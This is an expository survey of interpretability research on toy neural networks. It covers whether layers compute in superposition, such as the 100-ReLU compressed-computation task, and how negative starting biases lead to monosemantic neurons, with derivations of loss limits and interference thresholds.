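The number of dimensions needed can still depend on the standard of accuracy. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions m a stored vector needs if n on-or-off features have random directions, s of them are on, and each pair has its own threshold unit to read its AND. For very sparse features and the best threshold, all the outputs are correct with high probability once m exceeds about 2s · log n. Bringing the expected number of wrong outputs down to zero takes twice as many dimensions. This is because one misread feature can spoil many of the pairs that contain it, so a rare failure can add a lot to the average number of errors while hardly changing the chance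 that every output is correct. With the threshold midway between the readings for one and two active features, both requirements are four times as large.

### One hundred ReLU functions in fifty neurons

A design proves that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features. Each feature was active with probability 0.01 and, when active, took a value between −1 and 1.

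A fixed random matrix gave each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons read from this space and added its results to it, while a residual connection passed the original vector through unchanged. The xᵢ part of the answer therefore required almost no computation by the neurons, so the network needed them mainly for the ReLU part.

The baseline was a network that gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a feature gives a squared error of ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 when the feature is active. Half the features have this error and half have none, so the average across features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss than the baseline. It also treated all 100 features about equally, but its outputs were too small. For example, it gave about 1.6 instead of 2 for a feature with value 1.

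Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but they could not settle the question. They called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, and their typical overlap is about 0.03. The residual connection therefore adds a little of every active feature to every other feature's output. If M is the matrix of these overlaps with their signs reversed, the connection delivers x − Mx instead of x. The 50 neurons then have to supply

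ReLU(x) + Mx,

so the target contains a linear mixture of the features that nobody had intended to include.

To test whether this mixture mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on the new target. This layer reproduced the original results, and replacing M with random matrices had a similar effect. When they set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared.

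When a network trained with the mixture was then trained further without it, the loss immediately returned to the level of the 50-feature baseline. This suggests that the shared solution depends on the mixture, and that the mixture does more than help training find it. As the typical size of the entries in a random M increased from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03 and then rose again.

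The weights also suggested that the network relied on M, since its neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional subspace spanned by M's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues then constructed weights by hand from a factorisation of M. These beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths and produced a curve similar to the trained network's, but their loss was higher. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The evidence that the advantage depends on M is strong, but Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the trained network works.

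### A limit on the squared error

The advantage had to disappear without M, for much the same reason that a linear autoencoder gains nothing from overlap. The 50 neurons feed a linear readout, so the network's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 50 of the 100 output dimensions. Without M, the targets vary almost equally in every direction, so any such subspace misses about half of their total squared size. The baseline misses the same amount because it leaves out half the features.

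The average of ReLU(xᵢ)² is p/6, and the average product of two different targets is p²/16. The matrix of these averages has 99 eigenvalues equal to p/6 − p²/16 and one larger eigenvalue. The squared error, summed over all outputs, is therefore at least 50(p/6 − p²/16), while the baseline's is 50p/6. The greatest possible improvement is thus 0.375p of the baseline loss, which is less than 0.4% at p = 0.01.

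When M is zero, no network with 50 neurons and a linear readout can beat the baseline by a noticeable amount, however its neurons share the work. The loss alone therefore cannot show whether neurons share work, although Bhagat and colleagues reasoned that a network computing in superposition would still beat the baseline. The limit is looser when features are dense, and in that case they did find networks that beat the baseline without M. These networks computed half the features and added a roughly constant amount to the other outputs.

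The mixture makes a lower loss possible because the target then varies more in some directions than in others. If M is symmetric and has eigenvalue μ along some direction, the average squared size of the target in that direction is close to p times

1/6 + μ/3 + μ²/3.

This is 0.17 for μ = 0, 0.30 for μ = 0.3 and 0.10 for μ = −0.3. A network that covers only the 50 directions with the largest values misses less than half of the total. This fits the finding that the neurons concentrated on the directions with positive eigenvalues. It also fits the rise in loss for strong mixing, when the μ² term makes the values large even in the neglected directions. The calculation gives a limit on what any such network can achieve, but it doesn't show how 50 ReLU neurons get close to that limit.

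The absolute-value network avoids this limit because it has a ReLU after its readout, so its final outputs are not confined to a subspace. It can therefore gain from sharing neurons even under squared error.

### A shared code under other losses

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features. The network had 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and each feature was active with probability 0.02. They then changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power.

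An error of 1 on a single output adds as much to the squared-error loss as errors of 0.1 on each of 100 outputs, but it adds 100 times as much to the fourth-power loss. Training with the fourth power should therefore favor networks with a little interference on many outputs over networks that get any feature completely wrong.

To compare the solutions, they divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the others have equal errors, and close to 0 if all features have about the same error. With squared error the ratio was 0.999, so the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across random starting points.

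Under the fourth-power loss, the 50-feature baseline had 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding a constant offset for the ignored features only reduced this to 26 times.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then examined how the features were spread across the neurons. Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven neurons, which they call the feature's codeword, and small negative weights, averaging −0.02, on the others. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive feature activates its codeword, and the readout turns this pattern into a large value on the matching output. A negative feature pushes the neurons in its codeword below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero, as the task requires. Because the codewords overlap, an active feature also produces small false values on other outputs. The network limits these by shrinking all its outputs, and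 on average it returns 0.81 of the correct value when one feature is active.

To test this description, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The set of active neurons therefore does more to identify the feature than their exact activations do.

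They also rebuilt the network in a much simpler form that kept the codewords but used one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights and one for the scale of the readout. The readout was a pseudoinverse of the input weights, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix of this shape has. With these three numbers fitted, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

Codewords designed by hand did almost as well as the trained ones. The best design used five neurons per feature, spread the features evenly over the neurons and kept the overlaps small. Its loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. Random codewords of the same length gave 1.9 times the trained loss, or 1.36 times after adjustments to reduce their overlaps. The exact codewords therefore matter little, as long as they overlap only slightly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not fully explain the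 remaining gap, which comes from differences among the large weights and from small departures of the readout from a pseudoinverse.

Given the history of this task, they also checked whether random directions in 1,000 dimensions changed the solution. The embedded version gave nearly identical results, with the same codeword lengths and spread of errors. Using an exact inverse to remove the slight mixing between directions changed the loss by less than 1%. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but they did not check it for codewords.

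The codewords resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' design, but this network computes one function of each continuous feature, while the earlier design combines pairs of on-or-off features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also describe concurrent work by Gibson, who trained a network to detect which inputs are active and found binary codes in it too.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), found the same contrast between losses. They trained 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and measured the interference left by the best linear readout of each network's feature directions, divided by the minimum possible for that number of features and neurons. This ratio was between 18.6 and 32.3 after training with squared error, and less than 1.001 after training with the fourth power of the error. In the squared-error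 networks, some features were very hard to recover because their directions were much shorter than others.

However, random directions also give a ratio near 1, so such a ratio is not evidence of skill. A harder test is how many features can be active at once before a linear readout with a threshold is bound to fail for at least one feature. With 50 neurons, networks trained on the fourth power of the error passed with up to four active features, random directions with up to three, and networks trained on squared error with only one. The advantage of the fourth-power networks over random directions fell from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400.

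### Inferring a mechanism from a loss

Braun and colleagues compared their network with a sensible baseline, but the baseline made no use of the unintended mixture in the target. A network with a lower loss than a baseline is doing something the baseline doesn't, but not necessarily the calculation the experimenter has in mind. A loss close to the baseline's doesn't rule out that calculation either. Because of the limit on squared error, even a network that shared its neurons perfectly would, without the mixture, have had almost the same loss as one that ignored half the features.

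Looking at the features separately helps, but it would not have prevented the original mistake, because the network of Braun and colleagues responded to all 100 features in nearly the same way, as one would expect from a shared code. Similar errors across features are better evidence in the later experiment because its target contains only the 100 ReLU functions. Moving activations between codewords and rebuilding the network with three numbers provide stronger evidence, since they test a specific account of what the neurons do.

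Whether a trained layer computes in superposition depends not only on the number of features and neurons, but also on how the loss weighs many small errors against a few large ones and whether a later nonlinear step can remove the small ones. With the same 100 features and 50 neurons, changing the exponent of the loss from 2 to 2.5 turned a network of dedicated neurons into one that shared them.

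## Training a small network toward one feature per neuron

Whether neurons share features depends on more than the loss. Jermyn and colleagues kept the loss fixed, changed how training proceeded, and got networks that reached the same loss with very different neurons. In some, a large share of the neurons responded to most features, while in another nearly every feature had its own neuron. Starting the neurons with negative biases steered training towards the second kind of network in most of the settings they tried.

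### A network with room for every feature

The experiments used n = 512 independent features. Their values are distributed as in the ReLU output model. The usual p was 1/64, so about eight features were active in each input. A fixed random matrix P compresses the feature vector x into m = 64 numbers, and the network receives only Px. It computes

h = ReLU(W₁Px + b)

y = W₂h,

where h contains the activations of k neurons, usually 1,024.

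P fixes the feature directions at random and training adjusts only the layers that follow, whereas the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues learns its feature directions. The 512 features overlap in the 64 input numbers, but there are twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain any mixing of features. No activation function follows W₂, so the neurons have to filter out interference.

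Jermyn and colleagues trained this network on three tasks, all with squared error loss. The feature decoder must recover x. The random re-projector must output Qx, where Q is a second fixed random matrix that also compresses the features into 64 numbers. In the absolute value task, the input is the compressed difference of two random feature vectors, and the network must output the absolute value of each entry of that difference.

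To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation:

r = (largest activation) / (sum of the activations over all features).

A neuron that responds to a single feature has a score r of 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 has a score of 0.002. A neuron counted as monosemantic if r was above 0.999, which means the other 511 features together could produce only about a thousandth of the main feature's activation. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

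Such a score requires a suitable bias as well as suitable weights. Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors and a neuron's weights point exactly along one of them. Its overlaps with the other 511 have a typical size of 1/√64, or 0.125, and about half are positive. With a bias of zero, the neuron's activation is 1 for its own feature and adds up to about 25 across the others, which gives a score of 0.04. The largest of the 511 overlaps is usually a little under 0.4, so a bias of −0.4 silences the neuron for every other feature and raises the score to 1. W₂ can scale the remaining activation of 0.6 back up.

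### Equal loss with different neurons

The first experiment varied only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Every network was a feature decoder with 1,024 neurons and ordinary starting biases. Training used new random examples throughout, so the networks could not lower their loss by memorising a fixed set.

All the networks reached essentially the same loss, though it was slightly lower at higher learning rates. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to a large share of the features. At higher rates, more neurons were monosemantic. In the network with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half the layer.

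Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the highly polysemantic networks compute. The neurons in these networks don't resemble those in *Incidental polysemanticity*, where two features end up on the same neuron by chance.

The learning rate also had this effect when some features were much more common than others. In these runs, the frequency of feature i was proportional to i^−1.1, which is roughly how word frequency falls with rank in natural language. The most common feature was nearly a thousand times as frequent as the rarest. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning rare features, which add monosemantic neurons but hardly change the loss.

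Two networks with equal loss could sit in separate loss minima or at two points along a connected valley. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favour separate minima. They would expect monosemanticity to keep drifting in a valley after the loss levelled off, but it settled when features were equally frequent. However, the learning rate decayed to zero on a cosine schedule, which would also slow any drift.

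In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that a more direct test would be to match up the neurons of two trained networks, gradually change the weights from one network's values to the other's, and see whether the loss rises in between. The researchers had not tried this, and one of them proposed measuring how hard one would have to push a network's weights towards the other solution before the network switched.

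### Starting with silent neurons

In the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This pattern could have been a by-product of training. To find out whether negative biases lead to monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues imposed them from the start:

1. They gave the biases small random values as usual and then subtracted 1 from each. Before training, the typical input to a neuron is about √p, or 0.125 for p = 1/64, so no neuron activates.
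2. A silent neuron gives training no information about how to change its weights, so training would stall. They therefore applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which pulled them towards zero until neurons began to activate and the loss could guide training.
3. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so that the final network would sit in a minimum of the original loss.

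With this procedure, decoders trained at every learning rate, even very low ones, ended with similarly large numbers of monosemantic neurons. Their loss was as low as before or slightly lower. Each network still had 65 polysemantic neurons, which together supplied a small, nearly linear correction to the outputs. At the highest learning rate, 0.03, some other neurons kept large negative biases and almost never activated.

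The size of the shift made little difference as long as the starting bias was below about −√p. Jermyn and colleagues tested this for p from 1/16 to 1/256, where √p ranges from 0.25 to 0.06. With starting biases below −√p, between 30% and 50% of neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The share fell quickly as the starting bias moved closer to zero. The method also worked with power-law frequencies and with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, although GELU required a starting bias close to −1.

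The final loss function is the same with or without the shift, so the shift can only work by changing the path of training. A likely explanation is that a neuron with a strongly negative bias initially responds only to the few inputs that best match its weights, and training strengthens its response to those inputs before others can activate it. A neuron with a bias of zero responds to about half of all inputs from the start, so training adjusts it for many features at once.

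The method fails if the biases rise toward zero too quickly. Jermyn and colleagues found that sparser features need slower decay, because each one appears less often in training. At a fixed decay rate, the biases of networks with very sparse features had moved much closer to zero by the time the loss began to fall, and more neurons ended up polysemantic. Slower decay restored the monosemantic neurons but required longer training. The right decay rate therefore depends on the task, and Jermyn and colleagues call their approach "somewhat fragile".

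As remedies, they suggested setting the decay separately for each neuron, tying it to how fast the other weights are changing, or replacing it with a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value. In preliminary runs, such a penalty gave more monosemantic neurons than an ordinary start, but they had not settled how strong it should be. They had already tried adjusting the biases according to how often each neuron activates, and this did no better than the simple schedule. The reader who proposed the test of loss minima also suggested measuring the largest neuron input at the start of training and setting the biases just low enough to silence it, which would skip most of the stage in which only the biases move.

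### What an L1 penalty costs

A more common way to get sparse activations is to add an L1 penalty of strength λ. Elhage and colleagues reported that adding this penalty to the hidden layer easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They interpreted the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially those that do not line up with an axis.

To derive this cutoff, suppose a feature of importance I has its own axis in the ReLU output model, with weight w and no output bias. The model returns w²x, so the average squared error is pI(1 − w²)²/3 and the average penalty is λpw/2. Storing the feature lowers their sum only if I is above about 1.38λ, regardless of p. Spreading the feature equally over two axes multiplies the penalty by 1.41 and raises the cutoff to about 1.95λ.

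The same calculation shows that the model shrinks the features it keeps. Just above the cutoff, the best value of w² is ⅔, so the model returns only two thirds of the correct value. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* lists this shrinkage among the drawbacks of L1 penalties in sparse autoencoders, along with the need to tune λ.

Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder has more features than dimensions, so removing all superposition means dropping features. A weak penalty should increase the loss much less. At a loss minimum, a small change in the weights barely changes the loss, so Elhage and colleagues expected that one could remove a little superposition while barely raising the loss.

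Jermyn and colleagues added L1 penalties of various strengths to the decoder with 1,024 neurons. Strong penalties raised the task loss, and weak ones left more polysemantic neurons. The network with the bias shift had a lower loss than the best penalised network and about as many monosemantic neurons. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the bias shift, because the paper describes the penalised networks' starting biases inconsistently. The main text gives an average of zero, but the list of training settings gives a shift of −1 for the whole batch.

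The two methods can also work together, because an L1 penalty changes the loss, and therefore which minima exist, while the bias shift changes only which minimum training reaches.

L1 penalties have a further weakness in networks with separate input and output weights. Dividing W₁ and b by ten and multiplying W₂ by ten leaves every output unchanged but reduces the penalty by 90%. Bricken and colleagues note that sparse coding therefore has to combine an L1 penalty with limits on weight size. They add that L1 penalties can leave many neurons permanently inactive, so the network behaves like a smaller one with dense activations.

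Their own experiments produced negative biases without a penalty or a shift. They trained an autoencoder with 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. As the noise increased, the biases became more negative, up to a limit, and fewer neurons responded to each image, although none was permanently inactive. A neuron whose input is far below zero blocks noise that would partly pass through a neuron near the threshold. The interference in the toy decoder may favour negative biases for a similar reason.

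Bricken and colleagues also trained networks first with noise and then without it. The activations remained sparse, and final performance was worse only after the strongest noise. As with the bias shift, a temporary change early in training had a lasting effect. But the true features of these images are unknown, so the sparse activations do not show that each neuron represents one feature. In the discussion of the toy decoder, another reader asked whether noisy inputs would change the results and tentatively predicted that a little noise would affect only the polysemantic neurons. The researchers had not run that experiment.

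### Fewer neurons than features

So far the decoder has had two neurons per feature. Jermyn and colleagues also trained decoders with 16 to more than 512 neurons, once with ordinary starting biases and once with the shift. The difference in loss between the two starting biases depended on the number of neurons.

| Neurons (k) | Loss with the bias shift, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
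| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

In these runs, the shift does not raise the loss for networks with 16 to 128 neurons, but Jermyn and colleagues report slightly worse performance at 256, 384 and 512 neurons. They write that the shift can make networks more monosemantic without raising the loss, even if the features outnumber the neurons. This does not hold for all such networks, because those with 256 and 384 neurons also have fewer neurons than features.

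Equal loss in the smallest networks is also weak evidence that making neurons monosemantic does not hurt performance. Because the readout is linear, squared error is limited in the same way as for the 100 ReLU functions, and k neurons can remove at most about k/512 of the loss of a network that outputs only zeros. The limit is a quarter for 128 neurons, however the features are distributed among them. It is a half for 256 neurons, which leaves more room for one arrangement to do better than another.

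The same limit helps explain why the loss fell as Jermyn and colleagues increased the number of neurons to about 512, then changed little. Neurons added beyond that point mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The share of neurons that were monosemantic was highest with one neuron per feature, but the largest networks might have reached the same share with longer training. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons. However, polysemantic neurons also appeared in the wide networks with ordinary starting biases, which had enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

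With the bias shift, a large fraction of the neurons became monosemantic even when there were more features than neurons. This did not happen with ordinary initialization. According to an author's reply in the online discussion, these smaller networks represented some features with monosemantic neurons and others with polysemantic ones, rather than dropping every feature that lacked its own neuron.

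Language models probably have more features than neurons, whereas the main experiments have more neurons than features. When a reader raised this objection, the author agreed, but thought it might be possible to have more neurons than important features if extra neurons required little computation. Leaving out random connections to save computation had raised the loss too much to be worthwhile. The author also said that the researchers had not worked out what happens when neurons are few and features differ in frequency, which is closer still to language.

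### How many features are active at once

Extra neurons do not help if the 64 input numbers contain too little information to separate the active features. To find this limit, Jermyn and colleagues varied p while keeping 1,024 neurons. According to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, exact recovery needs m to be at least proportional to np · log(1/p). The constant factor is unknown, so the table compares np · log(1/p) itself with the results for m = 64.

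| p | Average number of active features (np) | np · log(1/p) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 33 | Many monosemantic neurons |
| 1/32 | 16 | 55 | The most monosemantic neurons |
| 1/16 | 32 | 89 | Fewer |
| 1/8 | 64 | 133 | Near the point where most features lose their own neurons |
| 1/4 | 128 | 177 | Almost no monosemantic neurons |

The number of monosemantic neurons starts to fall between p = 1/32 and p = 1/16, and np · log(1/p) passes 64 in the same range. Since the constant factor is unknown, the close match could be partly luck. Jermyn and colleagues use a rougher rule that ignores the logarithm and puts the change near np = m, or p = 1/8. They say their conclusions hold up to that frequency, though the decline is well under way by then. np · log(1/p) is also roughly the number of dimensions at which the large autoencoder of Guo and colleagues begins to store every feature.

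Networks changed only gradually across this limit. As p rose, polysemantic neurons became more numerous and more active, while monosemantic ones became fewer and weaker. Sharp transitions in their own toy models had led Elhage and colleagues to hope that every model might have a regime without any superposition or polysemanticity. Jermyn and colleagues, by contrast, saw no sharp transition in the decoder, and even their most monosemantic networks had a group of polysemantic neurons.

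### Two other tasks

Each output of the decoder is a single feature, so it may be unsurprising that its neurons also come to represent single features. The re-projector is a better test because each of its 64 outputs is a random mixture of all the features. With the bias shift, it also developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at a range of learning rates. Training therefore favored separating the features internally, even though the target mixed them together.

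The absolute value task was harder. Subtracting two feature vectors roughly doubles the number of active features, to about 16 per input, and makes some of them negative. Jermyn and colleagues used 2,048 neurons for the 512 features, twice as many as are needed to compute the task exactly with two neurons per feature. They also changed the score so that it adds together a neuron's responses to positive and negative values of each feature.

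Two results differed from those of the decoder. First, networks with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss, so the network with the lowest loss also had the clearest neurons. In the decoder, the loss barely indicated which network was easier to interpret. Second, the bias shift was not enough. Several networks that started with it were still largely polysemantic, and only a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases reliably produced monosemantic ones.

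Jermyn and colleagues suggest that a harder task takes longer to learn, so the biases pass through the useful range before the neurons have specialised. Slower decay produced more monosemantic networks, as this explanation predicts. Harder tasks would then need slower decay and so more training compute, which is a concern for any attempt to use the method on a language model.

### Later attempts

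All the features in these experiments were independent. Features that tend to occur together may be harder to separate, at least for methods that reward sparse activations. For this reason, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* concludes that reducing polysemanticity will require changing the data as well as architectures and training. Nobody seems to have tested the bias shift on correlated features.

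Specialised neurons can also appear without any intervention. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 clusters. In each cluster, the correct output depended on a different input coordinate, and the networks never received the cluster labels. Of about 3,900 active ReLU neurons, 16% had weights that pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. Two thirds of those, or about a tenth of all active neurons, received more than half of their activation energy (a measure based on squared activations) from inputs in that cluster.

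These figures are not comparable with those of the toy decoder, because a threshold of one half is much looser than 0.999 and each input belonged to only one cluster, so two clusters could not interfere within one input. The experiment still shows that a standard network can develop many fairly selective neurons when its task divides naturally into separate cases.

Researchers still disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance in larger networks. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts Wang and colleagues, who improved performance by making a model less monosemantic, with Yan and colleagues, who found that monosemanticity rises with a model's capacity. Results in the toy networks were also mixed, as the bias shift slightly raised the loss with 256 neurons but lowered it with more than 512.

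More recent attempts to train clearer neurons mostly limit how many can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), small language models that kept only their most active neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without the limit. The test measures how well a language model can use a short description of a neuron to predict when it will activate. It is less direct than the toy score because nobody knows the tested models' true features.

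Jermyn and Schiefer later turned to decoding networks that were already trained, and co-wrote Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* in 2023. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a later paper in that line of research, describes a way to train sparse autoencoders by adjusting each neuron's bias during training, so that the neuron activates rarely but does not become permanently inactive. This resembles the control of individual neurons that Jermyn and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for their fixed decay schedule.

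The method provably recovers all the true features if the data follow a particular statistical model and meet certain conditions. A variant that assigns different target activation rates to groups of autoencoder neurons worked on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and found more consistent features across training runs than the common alternative of keeping only the most active neurons. The language models' own neurons remain as polysemantic as before.

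## What the resulting network computes

To find out how the network uses its monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues split each feature decoder they had trained with the bias shift into neurons with negative biases, which are mostly monosemantic, and neurons with positive biases, which are mostly polysemantic. They then switched on one feature at a time, raised its strength from 0 to 1 and plotted how much each group added to that feature's output. The monosemantic neurons filter out interference and estimate the feature's strength, while the polysemantic ones add a small, almost perfectly linear correction.

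### One bend or two

In a network trained with p = 1/64, when a feature has a single monosemantic neuron, that neuron outputs nothing until the feature's strength passes about 0.4. Weaker signals are more likely to be interference from other features, so an output near zero has a lower expected error. Above the threshold, the output rises quickly toward the correct value but stays below it.

A ReLU neuron's output bends only once. If the bend serves as the threshold, the output above it is a straight line. For example, 1.4 · ReLU(x − 0.4) gives 0.28 for a strength of 0.6 and 0.84 for a strength of 1. No slope makes such a line accurate over the whole range.

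Some features have two monosemantic neurons, and their output line has a second bend at about 0.8. The line rises steeply between the bends and less steeply afterwards, so the second neuron must be subtracting from the output. For example, with made-up weights, 1.8 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 0.8 · ReLU(x − 0.8) gives 0.36, 0.72 and 0.92 for strengths of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Jermyn and colleagues interpret the pair as a rough classifier, in which a signal below the first bend is probably interference, one above the second is almost certainly real, and the steep section connects the two cases.

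In a network trained with rarer features (p = 1/256), the first bend came at about 0.3 and the second at about 0.6, and the outputs for strong features were closer to their correct values. This fits the explanation, because rarer features cause less interference. The published curves cover only four features from the first network and two from the second. The second network also had a slower bias decay, so p was not the only difference.

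### How high the threshold should be

A rough estimate of the interference shows whether these thresholds make sense. Suppose again that the feature directions are random unit vectors and that each neuron's weights point along its own feature's direction. The neuron's reading is then the feature's true strength plus interference, and the variance of the interference is approximately

(number of other active features) × (average of x²) × (average squared overlap).

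Guo and colleagues use a product of the same form for their autoencoder. Here the average of x² for an active feature is ⅓, and the average squared overlap in 64 dimensions is 1/64. At p = 1/64, about eight other features are active, so the variance is 8 × ⅓ × 1/64 ≈ 0.042 and the standard deviation is about 0.20. At p = 1/256, about two others are active, and the standard deviation is about 0.10.

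The observed threshold of 0.4 is thus about two standard deviations above zero, and the threshold of 0.3 is about three. Interference halves from the first case to the second, but the threshold falls by only a quarter. Detecting rarer features takes stronger evidence because inactive features outnumber active ones by 63 to 1 at p = 1/64 and by 255 to 1 at p = 1/256.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, analysed how interference determines the threshold in the ReLU output model with many equally important features. They found that the interference on each output behaves like Gaussian noise ν with some standard deviation σ, so one can write the output as

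ReLU(a(x + ν) + b).

The individual weights affect the loss only through a, b and σ. For very sparse features, the threshold should be proportional to σ√log(1/p). Going from p = 1/64 to p = 1/256 halves σ and raises the square root by 15%, so this formula predicts that the threshold falls to 58% of its value at p = 1/64. In the decoders, it falls to 75%.

The formula describes a limit. Minimising the expected error directly, with the standard deviations estimated above, gives a best single threshold of about 0.43 at p = 1/64 and 0.27 at p = 1/256. These are close to the observed 0.4 and 0.3, although the calculation leaves out the polysemantic neurons. Some false signals remain even at the best threshold. At 0.4, about 13 of the roughly 504 inactive features would exceed the threshold on a typical input, but by less than 0.1 on average.

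The same assumptions also give the best possible estimate for each reading, without limiting the output line to one or two bends.

| Reading | Chance the feature is active, p = 1/64 | Best estimate, p = 1/64 | Chance the feature is active, p = 1/256 | Best estimate, p = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.01 | 7% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 | 68% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 37% | 0.22 | over 99% | 0.60 |
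| 0.8 | 94% | 0.69 | over 99% | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | over 99% | 0.84 | over 99% | 0.92 |

At p = 1/64, the steep part of the ideal curve runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, which is where the two-neuron features have their bends. At p = 1/256, the steep part starts near 0.3, as observed, but ends well before the second bend at 0.6. The Gaussian assumption is less reliable at this sparsity because inputs have two active features only on average. About one input in twenty has five or more, which raises the standard deviation of the interference to 0.16 or higher.

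The table also suggests that the outputs stay below the correct values mainly because feature strength has an upper limit. Since no feature is stronger than 1, a reading of 1 often comes from a somewhat weaker feature with some interference added. Jermyn and colleagues instead attribute the low outputs to the chance that the feature is absent, but for a reading of 1 that chance is far below 1%, and the best estimate is still only 0.84 at p = 1/64.

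Training may move each neuron's weights away from its feature's exact direction. With a threshold of 0.3 it probably has to, because otherwise about four other features would each overlap enough to activate the neuron by itself. Small changes to the weights can remove these large overlaps, but they can't reduce the overall interference much. Cowsik and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that the standard deviation of the interference cannot fall below about 0.19 at p = 1/64 or 0.095 at p = 1/256.

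### The neurons that stay polysemantic

The number of polysemantic neurons left after the bias shift roughly equals the number of input dimensions, m. Jermyn and colleagues counted 33 for m = 32, 65 for m = 64 and 130 for m = 128, classifying a neuron as polysemantic if its bias was above 0.05.

For most features, these neurons' combined contribution starts within 0.005 of zero and rises almost linearly as the feature gets stronger. The slope is between 0.09 and 0.16, so at full strength the neurons contribute roughly an eighth of the feature's correct value.

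To examine all the features at once, Jermyn and colleagues ignored the ReLU and multiplied together the fixed projection P, the weights into the positive-bias neurons and the weights out of them. The resulting 512 × 512 matrix describes how these neurons pass each feature to each output. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. At most 64 can be nonzero because every feature passes through the 64 input numbers. The neurons therefore copy up to 64 dimensions of the feature space almost unchanged and discard the rest. Jermyn and colleagues call the matrix a low-rank approximation of the identity, which would return every feature exactly.

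The slopes fit this description. An orthogonal projection from 512 dimensions onto a 64-dimensional subspace has diagonal entries that average 64/512 = 0.125, in the middle of the observed range. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the linear readout with the lowest squared error is exactly such a projection.

According to Jermyn and colleagues, the tilt corrects for confidence, because even a weak signal might be a real feature and so the best output is never quite zero. That may be part of the explanation, but it predicts too small an effect. At p = 1/64, the best estimate for a reading of 0.2 is about 0.003, whereas a slope of 0.125 adds 0.025. A simpler explanation is that the 64 input numbers determine one part of the feature vector exactly, with no interference to filter out. The network can output that part with a linear map and use its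 monosemantic neurons to estimate the other 448 dimensions.

Positive biases keep most of these neurons active, so they behave almost linearly, as in the autoencoder with a ReLU and a bias on its hidden layer. The biases also add constants to the outputs. The decoder has no output biases to remove these constants, but the outgoing weights make them almost cancel out.

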